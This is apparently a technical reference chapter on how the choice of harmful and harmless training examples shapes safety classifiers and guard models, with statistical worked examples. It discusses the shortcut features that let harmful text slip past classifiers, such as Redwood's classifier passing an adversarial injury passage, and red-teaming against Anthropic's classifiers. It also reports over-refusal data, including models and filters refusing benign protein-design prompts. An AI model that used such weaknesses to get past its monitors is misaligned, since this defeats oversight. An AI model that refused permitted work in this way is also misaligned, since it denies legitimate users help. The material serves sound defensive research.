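A sceptic could say that synthetic data adds nothing to the constitution. If the policy team left romance scams off its list, an LLM working from that list won't write examples of them. Even a million examples would then have the same gaps as the team's definition.

A category's wording can produce more varied training data than the team had in mind. The team may write "fake bank messages" and picture one kind of email, while the generator produces text messages, phone scripts and letters in forty languages. A classifier trained on all of these learns something it couldn't have learned from the team's own few examples.

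The generator can also leave out content that the list covers. Suppose an LLM asked for "scams" writes a romance scam once in 5,000 attempts. About 82% of the time, a set of 1,000 examples will then contain no romance scams. Giving romance scams their own entry fixes this, though the fix only works for kinds of scam that someone thought to list. This is a good argument for HaloGuard's thousands of subcategories.

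The LLM can also add to the list, and so widen the definition, if the team asks it for new categories as well as new examples. Its training data covers far more scams than most policy teams have read about. If asked for every way to help a scammer, it might well suggest some that the team had missed, such as fake invoices and charity appeals. A person then has to decide whether each suggestion belongs, much as in a calibration session.

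The more worrying problem is that the generator settles open cases without flagging them. If the harmless list permits "crime fiction about scams", the LLM determines how much of the phone script each story includes, and every story enters the training data as harmless. Similarly, the LLM will produce a staff exercise whether it is asked for a harmful one or a harmless one, and the classifier will learn the label that came with the request. The classifier therefore learns the team's definition with the gaps filled by the LLM's tendencies.

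Some evidence suggests that such habits matter. Anthropic found that classifiers built on a model with ordinary safety training performed worse than those built on a model without it. The suggested reason is that safety training teaches a model a broader definition of harm than the constitution's, for instance that any discussion of explosives is harmful. This finding concerns the model that learns from the data, but the model that writes the data could introduce a conflicting definition in the same way.

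Most of the corrections described in this section came from sources other than the constitution and the generator. Anthropic found missing harmless topics by looking at what its classifier wrongly refused, and HaloGuard's developer noticed the bias against non-Latin script by testing harmless sentences. A company could also look for gaps before training. It could give twenty people the one-sentence rule but not the list of subcategories, ask them to write 500 examples of help with scams in total, and count how many fit none of the subcategories. If 40 don't fit, the list misses about 8% of what these people think of, and those 40 examples show what to add.

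## What goes wrong when the harmless examples are badly chosen

A company can find some of the gaps in its list of harmful subcategories by asking people to write scams. Gaps among the harmless examples are harder to notice, because the classifier can learn the wrong category even when every label is correct.

### What the ideal classifier learns

Suppose a company trains a classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Let $p(x)$ be the share of the positives that match text $x$ in every feature the classifier can detect, and let $q(x)$ be the same share for the negatives. As with the openings of the bank messages, the training penalty is smallest when the score equals the share of such texts that are positives:

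$$s(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The formula has no term for harm, so any feature more common among the harmful examples than among the harmless ones raises the score, whether or not it is related to harm.

To apply this to the leaflet for pensioners, suppose the classifier can detect two features. One is whether a text is about scams. The other is whether it is ready to use, meaning that it is a finished message that asks its recipient for something. Assume that the two features are independent within each class. All the positives are about scams, and 90% of them are ready to use. The negatives are random chats, of which 1% are about scams and 1% are ready to use. The leaflet is about scams but isn't ready to use, so

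$$p = 1 \times 0.1 = 0.1, \qquad q = 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099, \qquad s = \frac{0.1}{0.1099} \approx 0.91.$$

The classifier flags the leaflet at a threshold of 0.8. The company then replaces half of the random chats with harmless texts about scams. Of these texts, 1% are ready to use, such as staff exercises that the company has decided to allow.

| Text | Positives like it | Random negatives like it | Score | Mixed negatives like it | Score |
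|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 10% | 0.99% | 0.91 | 50% | 0.17 |
| Fake bank message | 90% | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| Soup recipe | 0% | 98% | 0 | 49% | 0 |

With the new negatives, the leaflet passes and the classifier still catches the bank message.

At this threshold, the classifier trained on random chats has in effect learned to flag anything about scams. An ordinary test on new texts from the same two sources wouldn't reveal this, because the classifier would catch every scam and flag only 1% of the harmless chats, for an accuracy of 99.5%.

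The company could also fix this example by raising the threshold to 0.95, because the leaflet still scores lower than the bank message. Suppose help with scams makes up 0.1% of real traffic and the random chats represent the rest. With $\pi$ for prevalence, the true odds that a text is harmful are

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This gives a probability of about 1% for texts like the leaflet and 90% for texts like the bank message. The leaflet scored as high as 0.91 mainly because half the training texts were scams. Random chats would therefore work well as a contrast class if the classifier could learn the exact ratio of $p$ to $q$.

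Real classifiers have to estimate that ratio from the negatives in their training data. A thousand random chats would include about ten on scams, which is very little to learn from. If only one chat in 10,000 is about scams, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand chats will include none. Then $q$ is zero for the leaflet and the bank message, so both score 1 and no threshold can separate them.

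### Negatives from remote topics

Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussion comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements containing words such as "gay". Those words were much more common in the toxic comments than in the rest. Adding harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used the same words reduced the bias.

Michael Wiegand, Josef Ruppenhofer and Thomas Kleinbauer showed in 2019 that the way researchers search for abusive posts can link abuse to particular topics in the data they collect. In one widely used set of tweets, words such as "football" and "commentator" strongly predicted abuse because many of the sexist tweets were about women who present sport.

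OpenAI's 2022 moderation model had similar faults. Markov and colleagues report that it could overgeneralise to anything of the form "X is hateful", and that it sometimes classified the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. Of the 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 were labelled undesired. The score that best fits those counts for the phrase alone is 17/21, or about 0.81.

They looked for such phrases by deleting words from training examples until the model's score fell below 0.8. On average, this cut an example from 722 characters to 16. Using keywords and other companies' moderation services, they estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. This is only partly reassuring, because a harmless leaflet that quotes a scam also contains an unsafe fragment. The check shows that the model's score depends on the right words, but not that it also depends on the text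 around them.

A company can search for positives by keyword and still avoid this fault. Redwood needed stories in which someone might get hurt, but few random excerpts qualified, so Ziegler and colleagues searched for sentences that probably described an injury, such as those with "sliced" and a weapon like "sword" but no food word like "bread". They then replaced the matching sentence with a new one from their story generator, and people labelled the result. About 10% of these training texts were injurious, compared with 2.4% of the randomly drawn test texts.

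The keywords thus selected a type of scene without determining its label. Most of the other 90% were presumably tense scenes in which nobody got hurt, so Redwood got many harmless examples near the boundary without writing any. The drawback is that the data probably contained few injuries outside typical fight scenes. Although Redwood's classifiers missed only four injurious test texts, most of those mention an earlier death or injury in passing, which is consistent with that scarcity.

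### Negatives from a different source or in a different style

Positives and negatives can cover the same topics and still differ in length, tone or format. If the features are independent within each class, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p_1}{q_1} \times \frac{p_2}{q_2} \times \cdots$$

Each factor is how common a feature is among the positives divided by how common it is among the negatives. A text with four irrelevant features, each twice as common among the positives, gets odds of 16 to 1, or a score of 0.94. So several small differences between the sources can be enough to flag a text.

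OpenAI's model gave high hate scores to texts that contained the "#" symbol. Markov and colleagues suspect this happened because many hateful training examples came from academic collections of short tweets. HaloGuard's early classifier made the same kind of mistake with non-Latin scripts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes a similar risk in training data for defences against prompt injection, where the attacks often come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or cover only a few topics.

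Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough demonstration in *False Sense of Security*. They trained simple classifiers on LLMs' internal activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But when classifiers trained on one benign dataset and one malicious dataset were tested on datasets they hadn't seen, they caught at most 43% of the malicious prompts in one dataset and 31% in another, and in some cases almost none.

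The choice of negatives may explain much of this. The malicious training prompts were mostly questions, while the benign ones came from Alpaca, a collection consisting mostly of instructions. The unseen malicious prompts were mostly instructions too. A classifier that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would have failed in just this way. Wang and colleagues don't test this particular explanation, but two of their other experiments show that form mattered a great deal:

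- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts.
- They then had GPT-4o rephrase some of the same harmless prompts. The classifiers now flagged at most 17% of them.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases and multiply the odds as in the formula above. Most of these were more than 95% accurate on prompts from the same datasets. This shows that a classifier could score very well on those datasets without any understanding of harm, though it doesn't prove that the other classifiers relied on the same words.

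Shortcuts may not explain every failure on new data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes an earlier study by Fomin of classifiers for malicious prompts. The classifiers' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones fell by 8 to 16 points on datasets left out of training, but the dataset-specific shortcuts that Fomin identified inside the models did not account for the drop. Another possible cause is that the new datasets contain kinds of harm that were missing from the harmful training examples, in which case better harmless examples wouldn't help.

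Redwood Research may have introduced a style difference between injurious and harmless examples when it added its contractors' rewrites to the training data. About 62% of the final type of rewrite were injurious, compared with 10% of the original training texts, so a text that looked like a rewrite was more likely to be injurious. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood says it suspects that much of the measured gain in robustness came from the classifier recognising "telltale signs" of these rewrites. A researcher later built a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass.

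Redwood also attributes such failures to the choice of harmful examples. Most of the contractors' rewrites were borderline, so the classifier was trained on few blatant injuries described in unusual wording. Redwood now considers its original announcement too positive.

A difference in style only matters if it is more common under one label than the other. Early in the project, Redwood Research trained its story generator on the first files of an archive in alphabetical order, and nearly all of them were stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. When a character in a test prompt was asked for his name, the generator had him answer "Alex" about 70% of the time. The sample was badly skewed, but the generator wrote both the injurious and the harmless sentences, so the name was probably about as common in each and would not have taught the classifier to associate it with injury.

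### Refusals as the main harmless answers

Developers often get harmless answers on dangerous topics by sending harmful prompts to a safety-trained LLM, and get the harmful answers from an LLM without such training. The safety-trained LLM mostly refuses, so the classifier's training data contains many refusals and few other harmless answers on those topics.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) checked two datasets that developers use to train guard models. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of these (10,651) are refusals, and every refusal has a harmless label. In the other dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals have a harmful label.

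Even if all those labels are correct, a classifier trained on them can learn that refusal language makes an answer harmless. Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on these datasets more often missed harmful answers that also contained such language. A classifier can also mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If nearly all the harmless answers about scams are refusals, the leaflet looks more like the harmful answers, because it provides what the user asked for.

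AEGIS2.0 added 5,200 synthetic safe answers that did more than refuse, for example by explaining the possible harm or offering a different kind of help. Two guards trained on this dataset or on one derived from it were much less affected by refusal language than the other guards. They also differ from those guards in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safe answers, but the result is what we would expect if those answers helped.

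Monitors that read an LLM's internal activations have a related problem with their harmful examples. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines a method that learns from 100 harmful requests an LLM refused and 100 harmless ones it answered. In this data, a monitor that detects harm and one that only detects an upcoming refusal would look the same. The original method also adds harmful requests that the LLM answered where possible, but LLMs answer so few of them that, for 14 of the 15 models tested, at least 95% of the harmful examples were still refused requests.

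### Harmful texts among the negatives

Companies sometimes use unlabelled traffic as negatives because nearly all of it is harmless. Suppose that a share $c$ of the negatives are in fact harmful, and that they are a fair sample of all harmful texts. A harmful text that resembles none of the truly harmless ones then gets the score

$$s = \frac{p}{p + cp} = \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If 0.1% of the random traffic used as negatives is harmful, the most blatant harmful example still scores 0.999, so the contamination hardly matters. It matters much more when a company searches for boundary negatives. If the company collects all its negatives by searching for "verify your account", and 30% of the results are real scams, even the most blatant scam scores only 0.77, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 catches nothing.

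Lowering the threshold would fix this, because evenly spread contamination reduces the scores without changing their order. Lowering it wouldn't help if most of the errors were in one kind of scam. Suppose the training data contains 200 similar romance scams, and hurried labellers marked 150 of them as harmless. The score that best fits those labels is 0.25, while fake bank messages still score close to 1. To catch the romance scams, the company would need a threshold so low that the classifier would also flag many harmless texts.

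It therefore makes sense to use random traffic without checking every text, as long as harm is rare, but to have people check the boundary negatives.

### Dialects and professions that the negatives leave out

The harmless examples can also leave out groups of people. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and compared the classifiers' predictions for tweets in African-American English and in Standard American English. The classifiers tended to label the tweets in African-American English abusive at substantially higher rates, whichever dataset they were trained on.

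This could have at least two causes, which need different remedies. If the training data had too few harmless tweets in this dialect, adding more would help. If the labellers mistook harmless tweets in the dialect for abuse, having the same people label more tweets would only strengthen the bias. The company would then have to change the guideline or hire labellers who know the dialect.

People in some professions regularly write about the subjects a harm category covers. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) notes that ordinary security tasks such as "authenticate user" appear disproportionately in the attack examples used to train defences against prompt injection. A defence trained on this data would then treat a security engineer's normal work as suspicious. A scam classifier could make the same mistake with a bank's fraud team, whose reports often quote scam messages.

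Such mistakes barely change the overall false-positive rate, as with Anthropic's chemistry questions. If fraud investigators produce 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic and the classifier wrongly flags half of their traffic, the overall rate rises by 0.05 percentage points.

### Remedies and their costs

Boundary negatives are the most direct remedy when the harmless examples are too unlike the harmful ones, but they have to resemble the harmless texts that real users produce. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) added 419 harmless prompts with security-related vocabulary to the training data of two prompt-injection detectors. This eliminated false positives on curated test prompts that followed similar templates, but did not fix them on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources, which are closer to real traffic. So a thousand leaflets written from one template may improve a scam classifier less than a hundred published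 by different charities and banks.

Harmful and harmless examples should come from matched sources so that they don't differ in style. HaloGuard's pipeline, for example, imitates the length and tone of real prompts for both labels. The company still needs real traffic among the harmless examples, which leaves a small imbalance. If all the harmful examples and half the harmless ones are synthetic, a synthetic text has twice the odds of being harmful. Other features can usually outweigh a factor of two, but a classifier trained on synthetic harmful examples and only real harmless ones could rely on the difference in source alone.

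#### Active learning

A company can also let its current classifier choose which real texts people should label next, a method called active learning. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in three steps:

1. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest model.
2. They selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5.
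3. They combined these texts, adjusted the mix so that the largest groups didn't dominate, and had people label them.

The test of active learning started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 texts and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or about 37 and 2 texts in a batch of 2,000. The classifier trained with active learning also improved more in every category than one trained on random samples.

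OpenAI presents active learning mainly as a way to find rare positives, but it also finds negatives. About 60% of the selected texts were safe, and many of them must have been texts that the model suspected or was unsure about. These are boundary negatives from real traffic that nobody had to think of in advance. If a scam classifier wrongly flags fraud reports, active learning will bring some of those reports to the labellers.

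Active learning has the same main weakness as OpenAI's label audits. If the classifier gives romance scams a score of 0.01, they can enter the sample only through its random part. Redwood found it hard to get around this. Labelling texts close to the threshold finds more mistakes. If scores are well calibrated, a text scored at 0.9% is nine times as likely to be injurious as one scored at 0.1%. But any other signal that reveals the classifier's mistakes, such as disagreement with a second model, could also be built into the classifier. Active learning also requires access to users' conversations, and the texts people have to label are harder than average.

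The company has to repeat the process when the chatbot changes. Developers sometimes train an LLM so that a classifier flags its outputs less often. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this tends to push the outputs close to the classifier's threshold, where false positives and misses are most common. Harmless outputs collected before such training may no longer resemble what the chatbot writes.

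#### Reweighting

Reweighting is the easiest remedy because it needs no new texts. The company makes some training examples count for more in the loss. If ten of its 1,000 random negatives are about scams, it can count each of the ten 99 times, so they carry half the weight of the negatives. In the ideal case, the leaflet's score then falls to 0.17, as it did with 500 new texts.

A real classifier might only memorise the ten texts, and a wrong label on any of them would also count 99 times. Markov and colleagues saw signs of memorisation in OpenAI's model, since some of the fragments that triggered it were nearly as long as the original examples. Reweighting also can't help when a kind of text is missing altogether, such as when the company has no leaflets.

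Weighting works better for correcting the balance between whole classes, when each has many examples. Redwood repeated its injurious texts up to five times to do this. *StepGuard* (2026), which covers guards for AI agents, reports that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples shifted the F1 score by 1.92 points without weighting and by 0.74 points with it.

### Whether boundary negatives raise the miss rate

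If a classifier is trained on many harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, it may start to pass the harmful ones too. This already happens in the scam example, where one in ten positives isn't ready to use, such as a half-finished bank message. The classifier detects the same two features in these texts as in the leaflet, so their scores also fall from 0.91 to 0.17. At a threshold of 0.8, recall drops from 100% to 90%, while the false-positive rate on harmless texts about scams drops from 100% to 1%.

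That seems a good trade, and the company could avoid most of the loss if the classifier could detect a third feature, such as whether a text pretends to come from a bank. But real boundary negatives can do much more damage. Karne (2026) found this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* when fine-tuning the prompt classifier Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of data.

Karne used 450 harmful requests, either in their original wording or in three versions that ranged from indirect to blunt. The harmless requests were ordinary chats, also either as written or in three versions. Some mixtures also included 1,350 boundary negatives from OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a large set of ordinary chats. In the table, "indirect" means indirectly worded, and the harmful requests in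 the third column are those a chatbot had answered.

| Harmful training requests | Harmless training requests | Recall, indirect harmful requests | False positives, indirect harmless requests | False positives, XSTest | Recall, 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original wording | Ordinary chats | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
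| Original wording | Ordinary chats and OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Three versions | Ordinary chats | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Three versions | Three versions of chats | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Three versions | Three versions of chats and OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Three versions | Three versions of chats and of safe requests with harmful-sounding words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

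The third row supports the objection. Adding the OR-Bench prompts cut recall on indirect harmful requests from 42% to 4%. According to Karne, those prompts are mostly indirect requests near a harmful subject, all labelled safe, so the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as safe. In the fourth row, only the harmful examples had indirect wording, and the classifier made the reverse mistake, flagging 16.1% of indirect harmless requests.

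When both labels included all three versions, false positives on indirect requests fell to 1.1% and recall was still 89%. This comparison is close to the direct test proposed at the start of this reference. Both rows used the same harmful requests and the same number of harmless ones (1,350), but different wording in the harmless requests changed the classifier's boundary. This is better evidence than Anthropic's experiment with and without its harmless list, which also changed the amount of data.

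Boundary negatives therefore raise the miss rate when they have a style that the positives lack. Matching the styles reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even with three versions on both sides, adding the OR-Bench prompts lowered recall on the other benchmarks from 55% to 44%. The mixture in the last row did better, with about half the false positives on XSTest and only a small loss of recall on those benchmarks. But Karne also changed the training method for that mixture, penalising the classifier for changing its scores on harmless texts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

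Another limit is that the experiment covers prompts, not outputs. The same procedure also produced the indirect requests in both the training and test data, which probably makes the results in the third and fourth columns look better than they should. Karne reports similar results for Llama Guard 3, so the results at least don't depend on one model.

A company can guard against the same mistake by checking which styles each new batch of boundary negatives introduces, adding positives in those styles, and measuring recall on them separately. For example, if its new leaflets all have a calm, official tone, it also needs scam messages in that tone. These should be easy to find, since many fake bank notices imitate it.

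## Testing whether the learned boundary is the intended one

A company that matches the styles of its harmful and harmless examples still has to check which category its classifier learned. The easiest way is to test it on a random part of the labelled data set aside before training, but that part has the same gaps as the training data. If one in 10,000 of the harmless texts in the test set is a leaflet about scams, wrongly flagging every such leaflet raises the classifier's false-positive rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

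A test set also becomes less informative each time the company uses it to choose between classifiers. Suppose the company trains 20 versions, each of which wrongly flags 10% of boundary negatives, and tests them all on the same 200 boundary negatives. If their mistakes are independent, the luckiest version will appear to flag only about 6%. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes PolyGuardPrompts as an out-of-distribution test, but the developer also checked the models on it at every major training iteration and adjusted the training data in response, so the final scores are probably a little too good. A company can avoid this by keeping one test set that nobody uses until the classifier and its threshold are final.

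### Four samples with separate scores

A fair test needs four kinds of text, because each can reveal mistakes that the others hide.

| Sample | What to measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random real traffic | False-positive rate for ordinary users | Contains too little harm to measure recall |
| Boundary negatives, such as leaflets that quote scams | False-positive rate close to the category | Doesn't show how common such texts are |
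| Clear positives, such as finished scam messages | Recall on plain cases | A classifier that flags everything gets full marks |
| Contrast sets | Share of sets with every label right | Covers only the edits that somebody thought of |

A combined score would be hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier flags 5 of 10,000 ordinary chats and 100 of 200 boundary negatives. The combined false-positive rate is about 1%, which greatly overstates the rate for ordinary users and greatly understates it for people who write about scams. Adding another 10,000 ordinary chats would roughly halve the combined rate, although the classifier hasn't changed.

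*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to get around an LLM's safety training, reports that two existing defences made an LLM refuse under 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding tasks on average. The same defences raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points on XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones.

### How many texts a claim needs

Suppose a classifier flags none of $n$ harmless texts. If its true false-positive rate is $F$, the probability of this result is $(1-F)^n$. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, we set this probability to 0.05:

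$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the classifier flags none of $n$ harmless texts, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of false flags is below about $3/n$. A company that wants to claim a rate under 0.1% therefore needs to test 3,000 harmless texts and get no flags. If the classifier flags one text, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim takes about 4,700 texts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so even a perfect score only shows that the rate is below 1.2% for prompts of that kind.

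The bound assumes that the texts are a random sample of the texts the claim covers, so 3,000 variations on one leaflet should count as closer to one text than to 3,000. The bound also doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. Anthropic reports that people made 198,000 attempts to get past its newer classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand. This rate depends on how many hopeless attempts people made, and an attacker who knows the one that worked can repeat it.

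Rarer harms require a lower false-positive rate, as in the phishing example. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% correctly flags 380 of a million texts and wrongly flags 4,998, so its precision is about 7%.

For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.038%. To show this by the $3/n$ rule, the company would need to run the classifier on roughly 7,900 harmless texts and get no flags.

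Measuring recall on random traffic is even harder. At this prevalence, people would have to label about 250,000 texts to find 100 harmful ones. Companies can collect clear positives separately, but recall on those may differ from recall on the harmful texts that users produce.

A compromise is to label a larger share of the traffic that an existing system flags than of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the difference, as Cisco did with its sample of real ChatGPT conversations. This saves a lot of labelling but can give unstable estimates. Each of the 1,000 conversations that Cisco presumed free of harassment represented about 0.1% of all traffic, so finding harassment in one of them would add about 1 per 1,000 to the estimated prevalence, which was about 9 per 1,000 for the whole category.

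### Benchmarks as definitions

A public benchmark saves the company from building its own test set, but its labels depend on somebody's definition of harm, which may not be written down. Berlin and Swanda point out that HarmBench has seven categories but no written criteria for where any of them ends, so users must infer the boundaries from the examples. HarmBench splits what other taxonomies call non-violent crime among several categories, including illegal activities, computer intrusion and copyright. Open-source testing tools such as Promptfoo and Garak include HarmBench, so its unwritten boundaries also affect how people compare commercial products.

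HaloGuard's evaluation left out a benchmark of toxic language because the benchmark's definition was too different from HaloGuard's. Under HaloGuard's constitution, someone who insults a chatbot isn't asking for harmful help, so the classifier is right to let the insult through, but that would count as a miss on the benchmark.

For the English benchmarks it did use, the developer reviewed 1,420 cases in which the classifier's answer differed from the benchmark's label. It compared each prompt with HaloGuard's constitution and judged the label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), the model wrong in 648 (45.6%), and the remaining 41 ambiguous. It judged the label wrong for 77% of the apparent false negatives but only 3% of the apparent false positives. After these corrections, the smaller model's false-negative rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

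Many of the corrections are persuasive. For instance, the benchmark labels both "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for a plan for world domination as harmful. Others look more like differences in policy. The developer counts a prompt about how to "stalk" Facebook photos as safe because looking at public photos is legal, but another company could reasonably flag it.

The developer calls the corrected rates conservative because it left the failures it hadn't reviewed uncorrected. But it reviewed only failures, which biases the results in the classifier's favour. If annotators often label harmless prompts as harmful, the classifier will sometimes make the same mistake. Its output then matches the label, so the false alarm counts as a success.

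In an invented example, a classifier is tested on 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless. It misses 95 of the prompts labelled harmful and flags 43 of those labelled harmless. Reviewers find that 73 of the 95 misses were actually harmless. Suppose that 45 of the 905 prompts it flagged in the harmful group were harmless too.

| Labels corrected | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
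|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Only those of the misses | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Those of the misses and the flagged prompts | 2.5% | 7.9% |

Reviewing only the misses makes the classifier look better on both measures, when its true false-positive rate is nearly twice as high as reported.

One of HaloGuard's corrected figures is also hard to explain. The smaller model's false-positive rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%. The developer attributes this almost entirely to misses that were relabelled as harmless, which increased the number of harmless prompts. The published percentages imply that the developer reviewed about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. If 490 false alarms are 4.3% of the harmless prompts, there were over 11,000 harmless prompts. The 700 or so relabelled misses would increase that number by about 6%, but a drop to 3.2% requires an increase of about a third. Averaging over benchmarks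 of different sizes might account for the difference, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

An outside check would make such a review much more convincing. People who don't work for the developer could relabel a random sample of all the test prompts, including those where the classifier and the benchmark agreed, without seeing either answer. They would need a written policy to apply. If the benchmark doesn't have one, they could use the developer's, but the result would then measure only how well the classifier follows the developer's policy.

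### Over-refusal and legitimate users

Over-refusal is the chatbot equivalent of a false positive. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines it as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Examples include refusing to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, or a pensioner how to recognise a scam.

OR-Bench uses an automated pipeline to generate prompts that might provoke such refusals. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts revealed a positive correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. The trade-off that XSTest revealed in a few models therefore seems to be widespread.

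Recent guard models do well on XSTest, the older and much smaller benchmark. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% for its guard, Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for a newer guard, LR-Guard. If both were tested on the full set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, Arbiter raised 12 false alarms and LR-Guard raised 10. Their F1 scores imply that Arbiter missed six unsafe prompts and LR-Guard missed nine, so the benchmark is too small to show which guard is better.

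*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that the classic over-refusal benchmarks were close to saturated. Yet the input classifier for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stopped 794 of 7,664 benchmark prompts, 517 of which were labelled benign. Some of those labels may be wrong, and the prompts are much closer to the boundary than ordinary traffic.

A company can find an upper bound on a deployed classifier's average false-positive rate without labelling anything, because false flags can't outnumber all flags. If the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, at most 0.05% of traffic is harmless text flagged by mistake. Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate for its newer classifiers, measured over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, is also an average. The false-positive rate for one profession can be much higher than the average, as with the fraud investigators,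 so a company has to test such groups separately.

Weidener and colleagues did this for biologists who design proteins. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version. In the borderline version, it comes from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and in the dual-use version, it comes from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. They sent every prompt five times to 19 models through the providers' public services, so the results reflect any filters the providers add.

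The models refused anywhere from under 1% to about 95% of the prompts. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, because some models barely refuse anything. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B were among the models with the fewest refusals, and each also refused only 1 of 75 attempts with a separate set of openly harmful prompts.

Weidener and colleagues therefore also compare models by Youden's $J$, here the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. (This is recall minus the false-positive rate, which came up earlier in the formula for contrast consistency.) A model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing both score zero. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the prompts, so its $J$ can't be above about 0.16. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's $J$ was 65% lower than earlier versions', with no improvement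 in detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests that it refused many more harmless ones.

Filters outside the models may be responsible for many of these refusals. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though the margin of error is wide (roughly 6 to 78). On the openly harmful prompts, every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a filter in the provider's infrastructure. The same filter is a likely but unproven cause of the refusals of harmless prompts.

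However, a filter can get a high $J$ without judging danger well. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research too, and the tiers depend on official lists of organisms and toxins. A filter that only looked up the target in those lists would get a nearly perfect score, even if it blocked a vaccine researcher and let through someone with a harmful plan for an unlisted organism.

### Changing the policy while keeping the examples

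Another way to find out what a classifier learned is to change the policy and see whether its verdicts change accordingly. In their image study, Piao and colleagues had people label the same images under five policies. They also trained an image-reading model on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The table shows some of the results for ordinary fine-tuning, scored by accuracy for policy 1, which forbids none of the images, and by F1 for the others.

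| Training | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| On policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| On policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that guardrails can't generalise across policies. We should expect the dramatic result from training on policy 1, since every training label was "safe" and the model learned to answer "safe" to everything. Training on policy 5 did much less damage. The score for policy 1 fell by only about seven points, or eight images, and the score for policy 2 by about one point, though they call these "severe accuracy drops". The clearest sign of overfitting is that training on policy 4 lowered the score for policy 5 by 12 points. Training with reinforcement learning, which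 rewards the model for correct verdicts, led to smaller gains and smaller losses.

More seriously, the untrained model hardly applied the policies. Under policy 5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so flagging every image would give an F1 of about 74. The untrained model scored 70.3, and even the model trained on policy 5 with reinforcement learning scored only 72.9. Llama Guard scored 100 under policy 1, 42.4 under policy 4, and zero under the other three, as we would expect from a guard that flags very few images under any policy.

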